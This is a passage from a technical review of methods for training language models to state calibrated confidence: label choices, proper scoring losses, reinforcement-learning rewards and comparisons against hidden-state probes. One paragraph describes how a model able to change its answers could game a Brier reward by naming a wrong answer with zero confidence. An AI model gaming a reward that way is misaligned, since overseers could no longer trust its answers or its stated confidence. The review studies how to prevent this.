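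The plan included a filter that kept only questions whose most frequent answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. The filter removed 893 questions, including all 729 that Gemma never got right. Of the 1,107 that remained, 963 had the label 95%, so a model could match 87% of the labels by always writing 95%.

The fine-tuned model did roughly that. On 1,000 new TriviaQA questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and it stated confidence at the top of the scale for 98.4% of its answers. This result met the plan's criteria for stopping.

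Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, with everything else unchanged.

| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | AUROC | Accuracy | Answers with top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Trained with the filter | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| Trained without the filter | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 0.501 | – | – |

The last row is a control that any such study should include. It uses the same answers and the same mix of labels but assigns the labels to questions at random. The model can still learn the response format and how often each number occurs, but not which number goes with which question. Its AUROC stayed at chance, so the gain in the third row comes from the match between questions and labels. The control is much less informative for the filtered version, because shuffling labels that are nearly all 95% changes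 very little.

The gain is large but less certain than a pre-registered result, because Cacioli made the change after seeing the first version fail and tested it on only one model with one random seed. Cacioli also reports an AUROC increase of 0.168 (95% confidence interval 0.132 to 0.203), although the two AUROCs differ by 0.220.

The fine-tuned model also stated almost only two confidence levels, 5% for 494 answers and 95% for 498. The answers given 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so both levels were too extreme by about 17 or 18 points. The split into these two groups alone accounts for the AUROC of 0.774. Among questions of similar difficulty, the fine-tuned model didn't reliably rank its answers better than the original model did.

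The labels make this outcome likely, because 85% of the questions had either zero or ten right answers. A model that only leans towards 95% still writes 95%, as in the 60-to-40 example above.

Accuracy fell by about 7.5 points with or without the filter. The filtered training text had no wrong answers, so they can't be the main cause. Cacioli computed the loss on both the answer and the confidence, while Jang and colleagues left the answer out of the loss and saw no drop in accuracy. This difference may matter, but the two studies also differ in model, task and LoRA settings. A drop in accuracy also makes the AUROCs harder to compare, because the fine-tuned model and the original model are rating different sets of answers.

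Cacioli reports that accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. The model trained on shuffled labels stayed at 56.1% and 0.523, and Cacioli takes this as evidence that the labels caused the improvement. But only 66 of that model's 498 responses contained a readable answer, compared with 470 for the model trained on real labels. The models also wrote their answers in different formats, which Cacioli read with separate programs. The 23-point accuracy gain after training on 2,000 trivia questions is more likely due to the answer format than to better knowledge.

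### Balancing the labels

Labels also cluster at the extremes in larger data sets. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled 50 responses per question, mainly to prepare models for later reinforcement learning, and found that 61% of their labels were exactly 0 or 1. They therefore drew the same number of training responses for each label value.

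They also change the label itself. For a question with measured accuracy $q$, a response with outcome $z$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) gets

$$c = \lambda q + (1-\lambda) z, \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

With two right answers in ten, $q$ is 0.2, so York gets 0.1 and Glasgow gets 0.6. A student that can tell the two apart can learn to give them different numbers. If it can't, the labels still average (8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6)/10 = 0.2, which equals the measured accuracy.

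Wang and colleagues prove that this mixture leaves the best confidence for each question unchanged under any strictly proper scoring rule, a score that, like the Brier score, doesn't reward exaggeration. But the proof treats confidence as a quantity and the training loss doesn't, so a model that always writes its most likely number could still state 0.1 for both cities. Drawing equal numbers of each label also changes the averages the proof depends on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and report that calibration remained comparable.

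Their loss keeps low-confidence examples in training without teaching the model wrong solutions. It covers the confidence tokens in every response, but the reasoning and answer only in correct responses. It averages each part over its own tokens and weights the two equally, so long reasoning doesn't outweigh the confidence. Cacioli's filter had the same purpose but achieved it by discarding the examples the model most needed.

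### Agreement without an answer key

Jang and colleagues and Cacioli both call their labels "self-consistency", but both count answers that match the answer key. Cacioli compares the fine-tuned model's AUROC of 0.774 with 0.999 for the ten-sample count and reports that one response recovers about 77.5% of the signal. This comparison is misleading because a user could not compute the count without already knowing the right answer. The fine-tuned model also recovers only about 55% of the count's advantage over chance.

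*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a model can't supply correctness labels for itself. Training on answer agreement doesn't require these labels, but the model then learns to report how consistent its answers are rather than how likely they are to be correct.

Eikema and colleagues use only the agreement among samples, in a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They sample ten responses to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a difficult factual dataset. The confidence of each response is the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. They convert this share into one of nine hedges, from "impossible" to "certain", using a table based on research into how people interpret such phrases. Another language model then works the hedge into the response, or a template appends it.

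For York, seven of the other nine samples agree, which gives 0.78, or "quite likely". For Glasgow, one of nine agrees, which gives 0.11. The training text would therefore say it is almost impossible that Glasgow was the UK's first European City of Culture, which matches the model's samples but is false.

The researchers keep all the responses, including the wrong ones, because they want the model to give each answer as often as before. If adding a hedge never changes the claim, the hedged responses contain each answer in the same proportion as the originals. Keeping only the right answers would change these proportions.

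The table below gives cMFG, the faithfulness score described earlier, on PopQA.

| Faithfulness (cMFG) | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for uncertainty | Fine-tuned, hedge within the sentence | Fine-tuned, hedge appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

A model could score 0.75 by sounding 50% sure of everything, but OLMo2 13B used "possible", the middle hedge, in only 7% of its answers, which rules out that explanation for these figures. Its accuracy on PopQA fell only slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%. The method also worked with a different set of hedges, scoring 0.80.

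The same model called its own answer "impossible" 34% of the time and "almost impossible" another 20%. Low confidence is reasonable given how rarely the model is right on PopQA. But saying it is impossible that someone directed a film reads as a claim that they didn't, when the only evidence is that the model's samples disagree. "I don't know, but my best guess is" would express that uncertainty better.

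Eikema and colleagues recognise that a model trained on agreement can remain confidently wrong, which is the main limit of this method. In their view, earlier training should make the model's answers correct, and fine-tuning should teach it to report whatever uncertainty it already has.

### Counting how the wrong answers differ

In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) combine measured accuracy with the spread of the wrong answers. They argue that accuracy alone misses a difference in the model's state. A model that wrongly answers York ten times has the same zero accuracy as one that names ten different wrong cities, but only the repeated answer suggests a firm belief.

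Their target, CogConf, uses entropy as a measure of spread. If the wrong answers fall into groups by meaning with shares $p_k$, their entropy is $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when they are all the same and highest when they all differ. With measured accuracy $a$, a share $u$ of responses that decline to answer, and $N = 10$ samples, the target is

$$\mathrm{CogConf} = \begin{cases} \lambda\,(1-u)\left(1 - \dfrac{H}{\log N}\right) & \text{if } a = 0 \\[2ex] a + \lambda\,(1-a)\,\dfrac{H'}{\log N} & \text{if } a > 0 \end{cases}$$

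Here $\lambda$ is 0.25, and $H'$ is the entropy when refusals to answer count as one more group of wrong answers. Ten answers of York give a target of 0.25, while ten different wrong cities give 0. If two samples are Glasgow and the other eight are eight different wrong cities, the target is 0.38, compared with a measured accuracy of 0.2.

The methods produce very different labels from the same ten samples, eight for York and two for Glasgow:

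| Label | York (wrong) | Glasgow (right) | Needs an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jang and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes |
| Hager and colleagues, before recalibration | 0.80 | 0.20 | only to recalibrate |
| Cacioli, without the filter | 0.25 | not in the training text | yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.60 | yes |
| Eikema and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.11 | no |
| Li and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes |

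Li and colleagues train the model with reinforcement learning instead of example texts. Each response gets a reward that falls as its stated confidence moves away from CogConf, plus a bonus of 0.25 if the answer is right. They also ran the same training with plain measured accuracy as the target. The figures are averages over TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions.

| | ECE, original | ECE, measured accuracy | ECE, CogConf | AUROC, original | AUROC, measured accuracy | AUROC, CogConf |
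|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.265 | 0.102 | 0.075 | 0.594 | 0.614 | 0.642 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.273 | 0.148 | 0.078 | 0.610 | 0.702 | 0.727 |

CogConf's better calibration is surprising, because both of its adjustments can only raise the target above measured accuracy. A target of 0.25 is too high for questions that the model always gets wrong. The adjustment makes more sense when the model is sometimes right. If the correct answer, Glasgow, appears twice and every other city once, a model that gives its most likely answer will be right more often than its random samples are. CogConf also predicted whether the final answer was right slightly better than measured accuracy did. For Llama, its AUROC was 0.881, against 0.850 for measured accuracy.

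Most of Llama's improvement in ECE came from training on measured accuracy. CogConf lowered ECE by a further 0.027 for Llama and 0.070 for Mistral. Li and colleagues report a single figure for each setting, and reinforcement learning results can vary from run to run, so the smaller difference may not replicate.

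## Can right and wrong outcomes alone teach a model to state its confidence?

A model can learn to state its confidence from a single mark for each answer, right or wrong. The training loss must be a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which is lowest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. This method avoids sampling each question many times to measure accuracy, and it doesn't need the hidden states that a probe reads.

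If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected Brier loss splits into two parts:

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = c^2 - 2pc + p = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the squared term is zero at $c = p$, so the average penalty is lowest there. On the City of Culture question, with two right answers in ten samples, the average penalty is 0.58 for a stated confidence of 0.85 and 0.16 for a stated confidence of 0.2. Each response is labelled either 0 or 1. The eight wrong responses pull the stated confidence towards 0 and the two right ones pull it towards 1, each in proportion to its distance from the label, and the pulls balance at 0.2.

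When trained on single outcomes, a model that can tell York from Glasgow lowers its loss further by giving them different confidences. A measured-accuracy label shared by both would not train it to do this. But single outcomes are noisy because each is an accuracy measured from one sample. At $p = 0.2$, the typical error is 0.4, compared with 0.13 for ten samples.

The usual fine-tuning loss would not work with these marks, because it teaches the model to write the most common label, which is 0 for this question.

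### A loss over the confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, replace the usual loss at the place where the model writes its confidence. They take the probabilities $q_0, \dots, q_{100}$ that the model gives to the tokens 0 to 100, rescaled to add up to 1, and compute

$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its number at random from those probabilities. Unlike the usual loss, it treats the tokens as quantities. After the wrong answer York, the token 85 costs 0.72, 66 costs 0.44 and 5 costs 0.0025. By the derivation above, token $i$ costs $(i/100-p)^2 + p(1-p)$ on average, so the loss is lowest when all the probability is on the percentage nearest to $p$.

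The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which usually take several steps of reasoning to answer. They used one response per question, and training took four minutes on four GPUs.

| HotpotQA, before → after | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.688 → 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.686 → 0.718 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.520 → 0.791 |

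Training removed nearly all of Llama's calibration error but only slightly improved how well it ranked its answers by confidence. Ministral's ranking improved from near chance to good. Qwen remained badly calibrated, even though the loss has the same minimum for every model. The proof identifies that minimum but doesn't guarantee that training on 2,000 examples will reach it. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the architecture and the optimisation.

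The training carried over to another way of stating confidence. When the researchers asked the trained Llama for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage, its AUROC averaged 0.651 over five datasets, compared with 0.572 for the original model.

ConfTuner's loss does not train the model to change its answers. Xi and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-14B on the model's own TriviaQA responses. Accuracy on TriviaQA was 72.9% before training and 73.7% after, while ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.048. The out-of-domain scores were close to those of Probe-SD.

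However, ConfTuner trains only the final score, and a reasoning model may also state a confidence in its chain of thought. A response could, for example, call York about 85% likely in its reasoning and then end with "York, 30". About 22% of the responses in this test included a confidence in the reasoning. Among them, ConfTuner's final score differed from the earlier number by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the original model and 0.1% for Probe-SD, whose training text changes both numbers together.

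In about 6% of all responses, the confidence stated in the reasoning conflicts with the final score. ECE and AUROC miss this problem because they use only the final score, but someone who reads the reasoning can't tell which number the training has calibrated. Xi and colleagues note that ConfTuner was designed for models that don't reason first. They also trained it only once, so the rate could differ in another run.

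### A logarithmic reward for confidence

Reinforcement learning offers another way to use outcomes. The model generates responses, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the tokens of better-rewarded responses more likely. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, treat a stated confidence as a bet on the answer:

$$R = \begin{cases}\log c & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \log(1-c) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

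This rule is proper too. The expected reward is $p\log c + (1-p)\log(1-c)$, whose slope $p/c - (1-p)/(1-c)$ is zero at $c = p$. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing near-certain wrong answers much more heavily. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, whereas the Brier loss never exceeds 1. Complete certainty in a wrong answer would carry an infinite penalty, so the researchers clip the confidence to stay slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

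Llama-3-8B was trained on TriviaQA with LoRA. The model first answers the question, then generates a confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step, with the answer held fixed. It is trained only on the confidence tokens. A training run took seven days on one GPU.

On TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Four other models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, reached AUROCs of 0.865 to 0.907, and their accuracy changed by at most two points. Their calibration varied more, with ECEs from 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.148 for Qwen2.5-3B.

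The results also transferred unevenly. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the Llama-3-8B model trained on TriviaQA had an ECE of 0.115, compared with 0.448 for the original. On CommonsenseQA its ECE was 0.293, slightly worse than the original's 0.282, although its AUROC was higher there as well (0.639 against 0.543).

### Rewarding the answer as well

Holding the answer fixed stops the model from lowering its loss by choosing wrong answers. If the model states $c = p$, its expected Brier loss is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model that could change its answers to improve this score might name Paris as the first UK City of Culture, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

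Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train answers and confidence together by adding a point for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

A right answer receives a reward of 0.99 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 0.36 if it states 0.2. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.2. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$ as its confidence, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

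The logarithmic rule doesn't have this property. With calibrated confidence, the expected reward would be $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is negative for any $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. A model whose best answer had a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average by giving it, but 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Giving more weight to correctness narrows this range but can't eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty is unbounded. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule works if correctness has enough weight.

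They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, and finally its confidence. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correctness. The out-of-domain figures are averages over six other datasets.

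| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Accuracy, out-of-domain | ECE, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, rated by a second 7B model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| The same, rated by a linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
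| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness seems to have stated almost 100% for every answer. With 63% of answers right, that would produce exactly an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. RLCR removed the overconfidence but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and it did at least as well as a second language model trained to rate the answers. But stating 62% for every RLCR answer would be enough to lower the Brier score from 0.37 to about 0.235, so only about 0.025 of RLCR's improvement to 0.21 comes from telling better answers from worse ones.

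The reward improves calibration much more than the written analysis of uncertainty does. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut its average response from 249 tokens to 113.

In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR was about as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning (72.7% against 72.9%) and had a lower ECE (0.10 against 0.26). Its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the separate rating model's did, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand, on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, raised the AUROC to 0.78 but cut out-of-domain accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that forgetting caused the drop.

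### Confidence values that the model never tries

Even with a proper reward, a model learns nothing about confidence values it never states. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was concentrated near the top of the scale for wrong answers too.

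They show how this slows learning. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states confidence value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the model's average reward. The push on $\eta_i$, the raw score that the network gives to that value before turning scores into probabilities, is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Consider a question with $p = 0.2$ and a model that states either 95% or 20%. If the two are equally likely, the push towards 20% is 0.14. If the model states 20% only once in a thousand times, the push is 0.0006, even though 20% is still an equally good answer. In practice, training estimates the push from a limited number of samples, and a batch of 16 responses would include the rare value less than 2% of the time.

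The formula describes the average update from one question. Wang and colleagues' algorithm also rescales rewards within each group of samples, and learning on one question affects others, so the real slowdown may be smaller. But when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, they saw the expected pattern. ECE fell during training while AUROC did not rise, and the model kept stating only a few different confidence values per question. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

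Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem. If a training text contains the number 20, the push towards that token is $1 - \pi_i$, which is strongest when the token is rare. (ConfTuner's loss does not share this advantage. It takes every confidence token into account without sampling, but its push still contains the factor $q_i$.)

Wang and colleagues therefore add a supervised stage, CalibSFT, before reinforcement learning. It uses the balanced labels described earlier, which combine the model's measured accuracy on a question with whether the particular response was correct. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight out-of-domain benchmarks.

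| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | Accuracy, out-of-domain | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 45.4% | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
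| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.811 | 43.7% | 0.240 | 0.699 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 67.6% | 0.143 | 0.870 | 45.6% | 0.189 | 0.739 |

Three other reinforcement learning methods improved in the same way. Across all five methods, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 points out-of-domain. RLCR also improved on Gemma4-E2B, where its average ECE over six benchmarks fell from 0.234 to 0.125.

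The same table suggests that crowded confidence values are less of a barrier than the theory implies. RLCR without the extra stage has an AUROC of 0.824 on mathematics, well above the original model's 0.719, so it learned to rank answers better, regardless of how AUROC changed during training. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also started from a model that mostly stated a confidence of 8 or higher out of 10, and its stated confidence spread over a much wider range during training.

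The remedy also loses some of the appeal of outcome training, because CalibSFT needs 50 marked answers sampled for each question to build its labels. The best results in the table therefore come from combining outcomes with measured accuracy.

### Training without reference to hidden states

These losses and rewards depend only on the stated confidence, or its token probabilities, and on whether the answer was right. They don't use hidden states, so a model can learn to use its internal correctness signal only indirectly. Training strengthens anything that helps the stated number predict the outcome. That might be the internal signal that a probe detects, the wording of the question or, in Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment, the absence of a relevant paragraph from the prompt.

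Bani-Harouni and colleagues believe that their training teaches the model to use its internal information. In their tests, the stated confidence ranked answers better than a trained probe for four of the five models. For Llama-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.859 for stated confidence and 0.817 for the probe. This fits their view but isn't direct evidence for it, since the training would reinforce the use of any other equally useful cue just as much. The two methods were also scored on different sets of answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, 42% of the answers in the stated-confidence test were right, compared with 25% in the probe test.

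Outcome training can even work when the model stating its confidence can't access the answering model's hidden states. Li, Wu and colleagues used ConfTuner to train Llama-3.1-8B to rate its confidence in GPT-4o's answers. Across five datasets, Llama's ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Llama could use only the text and its own knowledge. The AUROC gain of 0.033 was smaller than the gain of 0.082 when Llama rated its own answers. Llama's access to its own internal signal could explain the difference, but so could the difficulty of judging a stronger model's mistakes.

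## Which training target closes more of the gap, and why?

In the most direct comparison so far, labels from a probe brought stated confidence closer to the internal correctness signal than labels from measured accuracy or answer agreement did. Xi and colleagues trained the same models on the same questions and changed only the labels. Most other studies use only one kind of target and their own models and test sets, so their results are hard to compare.

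One way to express such results is the share of the internal–verbal gap that training closes:

$$\text{share}_{\mathrm{ECE}} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{probe}}}, \qquad \text{share}_{\mathrm{AUROC}} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{after}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{before}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{before}}}$$

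A share of 0% means that training changed nothing, and 100% means that stated confidence became as good as the probe's score.

On the three out-of-domain test sets, Qwen3-14B's stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.542, compared with about 0.056 for the probe. Training on probe scores (Probe-SD) lowered the ECE of stated confidence to 0.113, closing about 88% of the gap. Training on measured-accuracy labels lowered it to 0.227, closing about 65%. Xi and colleagues report the averages but not these percentages, which are calculated from them.

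The researchers ran the probe on the original model's answers but scored each student on its own new answers, which are right slightly more often. This higher accuracy alone reduces overconfidence a little. Even a student fine-tuned on the original, uncorrected scores closed about 4% of the gap.

The share of the AUROC gap closed is less stable. Xi and colleagues ran the probe on two batches of answers, and its out-of-domain AUROC averaged 0.815 on one and 0.795 on the other. Probe-SD raised the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.715 to 0.783, which closes 68% of the gap using the first batch and 85% using the second. The ECE shares barely depend on the batch (88% or 89% for Probe-SD).

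The fraction of the gap closed is meaningless when the gap is tiny. In the forecasting model that Sarfati and colleagues studied, the stated probability had an AUROC of 0.758 and the probe had 0.756. Raising the stated probability's AUROC to 0.80 would count as closing −2,100% of that gap.

Rescaling alone can also close a large share of the ECE gap. On TriviaQA, isotonic regression closes 101% of Qwen's ECE gap but none of its AUROC gap.

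### One recipe, different labels

For the controlled comparison, Xi and colleagues kept the Probe-SD recipe but replaced the probe's score with either the question's measured accuracy or answer agreement. They also tested rescaling and, on Qwen only, Li and colleagues' ConfTuner, which trains on single right-or-wrong outcomes. The figures below are out-of-domain averages.

| | Qwen ECE | Qwen AUROC | Qwen Brier | Ministral ECE | Ministral AUROC | Ministral Brier |
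|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 | 0.634 | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| Rescaled, isotonic regression | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 | 0.316 | 0.636 | 0.267 |
| Rescaled, Platt scaling | 0.294 | 0.715 | 0.245 | 0.341 | 0.636 | 0.280 |
| Answer-agreement labels | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 | 0.169 | 0.722 | 0.192 |
| Measured-accuracy labels | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 | 0.251 | 0.734 | 0.234 |
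| Probe labels (Probe-SD) | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 | 0.140 | 0.783 | 0.154 |
| Question-level probe labels (Probe-SD-Q) | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 | 0.089 | 0.789 | 0.131 |
| ConfTuner | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 | – | – | – |

For each model, the four kinds of label produced students of nearly equal accuracy (27.8–28.1% for Qwen), so different answers can't explain the differences in calibration. The probe labels also gave better calibration in-domain. On TriviaQA, Qwen's ECE was 0.012 with question-level probe labels, 0.024 with ordinary probe labels, 0.063 with agreement labels and 0.093 with measured-accuracy labels.

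Measured-accuracy labels do surprisingly badly. The Qwen student trained on them has a Brier score of 0.220, which would improve to about 0.174 if it simply stated each test set's overall accuracy after every answer, though that requires knowing the accuracy in advance. On Ministral, agreement labels did better than measured accuracy on ECE and Brier score, even though they don't need an answer key.

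ConfTuner ranks answers better out-of-domain than any other method, and its AUROC of 0.815 matches the probe's. Most of its lead over Probe-SD-Q comes from SimpleQA-Verified, where very few answers are right. On NQ-open, it ranks answers slightly worse than Probe-SD-Q (0.777 against 0.800). Its lower Brier score is partly a side effect of getting fewer answers right, since Brier scores are naturally lower when 5% of answers are right than when 8% are. Relative to the constant-accuracy score, the gain is about 0.029 for ConfTuner and 0.035 for Probe-SD-Q, which is too close to pick a winner.

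ConfTuner also started from the finished reasoning model, whereas the Probe-SD students in the table started from the base model. When Probe-SD started from the finished model, its out-of-domain ECE was 0.135, its AUROC 0.774 and its Brier score 0.154, all worse than ConfTuner's. The comparison uses a single ConfTuner run, and ConfTuner doesn't train any confidence expressed in the chain of thought. But for the final confidence score alone, the comparison doesn't show that a probe is a better source of training signal than plain outcomes.

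Xi and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for both correctness and a good Brier score. In their longest run (437 steps), Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. This looks like the problem Wang and colleagues described, in which the model never tries low confidence values and so never learns to use them. Xi and colleagues tuned these runs only lightly, so the failure is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

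### A more accurate label, a worse student

Training on measured accuracy produced a less calibrated student than training on the average probe score, even though measured accuracy should be the better label. Over ten samples, its typical error is less than half that of the average probe score.

The two labels differ in how they rank the training questions and in which values they use. Measured accuracy has more values near 0 and 1, while probe scores are less extreme. To find out which difference matters, Xi and colleagues trained two hybrid students, each with the ranking from one label and the values from the other. An invented example with three questions shows how the swap works:

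| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Probe score | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy's ranking, probe's values | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Probe's ranking, accuracy's values | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The third row keeps the order of the labels in the first row, with A lowest and C highest, but uses the numbers from the second row. The fourth row uses the second row's order and the first row's numbers. The results for Qwen are averages over three training runs, including a new run of the measured-accuracy student. The last column gives the correlation between a student's average stated confidence and its own training label, on 1,000 training questions.

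| Ranking | Values | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, out-of-domain | AUROC, out-of-domain | Fit to own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.745 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.751 | 0.872 |
| Probe | Accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.759 | 0.903 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.920 |

Training on the probe's values with accuracy's ranking halves the ECE on TriviaQA but doesn't lower it out-of-domain. Training on the probe's ranking with accuracy's values lowers the out-of-domain ECE to 0.145, about 70% of the way from the accuracy-trained student's ECE to the probe-trained student's. Across training runs, the out-of-domain ECE was 0.143–0.147 with the probe's ranking and 0.232–0.234 with the probe's values.

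Adding the probe's values to the probe's ranking lowered the out-of-domain ECE from 0.145 to 0.113 and raised the AUROC from 0.759 to 0.783. So the values matter too, if the student can reproduce the ranking. Xi and colleagues conclude that the values help only where the test questions resemble the training questions, but that is true only of the ranking from measured accuracy, not of the probe's ranking.

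### Can a student learn only what the hidden states contain?

Xi and colleagues attribute the advantage of the probe's ranking to what a student can learn. A probe computes its score from the model's hidden state, so a similar model can learn to produce a similar score. Measured accuracy also reflects things the hidden state doesn't reveal. For example, two questions about obscure towns may produce similar hidden states, even though the model happens to get one right and the other wrong. A student can memorise the labels for its training questions, but this doesn't help with new ones.

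The fit column supports the explanation. Students reproduced their training labels more closely when the ranking came from the probe, whichever values they had.

On 134 of the 1,000 TriviaQA test questions, answer agreement was far below the probe's score. The original model was right about 77% of the time on these questions, but agreement averaged only about 0.39, apparently because differently worded right answers were counted as different answers. The student trained on agreement mostly did not inherit this error, although Xi and colleagues write that it did. Its stated confidence on these questions was 0.04 above its accuracy, whereas agreement was about 0.38 below the original model's accuracy. On the fifth of questions where probe and agreement differed most, the student's stated confidence differed from the agreement score by 0.415 on average and from the probe's score by only 0.126,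 even though the student was never trained on probe scores.

The probe's ranking also helps mostly on questions that the model can't answer. The four Qwen students together answered 1,668 of the 3,000 out-of-domain questions correctly less than 5% of the time. These questions account for 92% of the difference in Brier score between the measured-accuracy student and the hybrid with the probe's ranking. The measured-accuracy student's average stated confidence on them was 0.292, and the hybrid's was 0.178.

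This rules out the simplest objection to measured accuracy, that a count over a few samples is too noisy. The noise is largest for questions the model gets right about half the time. If the model never answers a question correctly, every sample is wrong and the label is exactly right. The measured-accuracy student still failed to learn these labels. On 104 training questions with a measured accuracy below 0.05, its average stated confidence was off from its own label by 0.27, versus 0.14 for the two students trained with the probe's ranking.

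But the explanation is incomplete. A student that can't distinguish two groups of questions could learn the average of their labels, which would be well calibrated. Something must prevent the student from learning that average.

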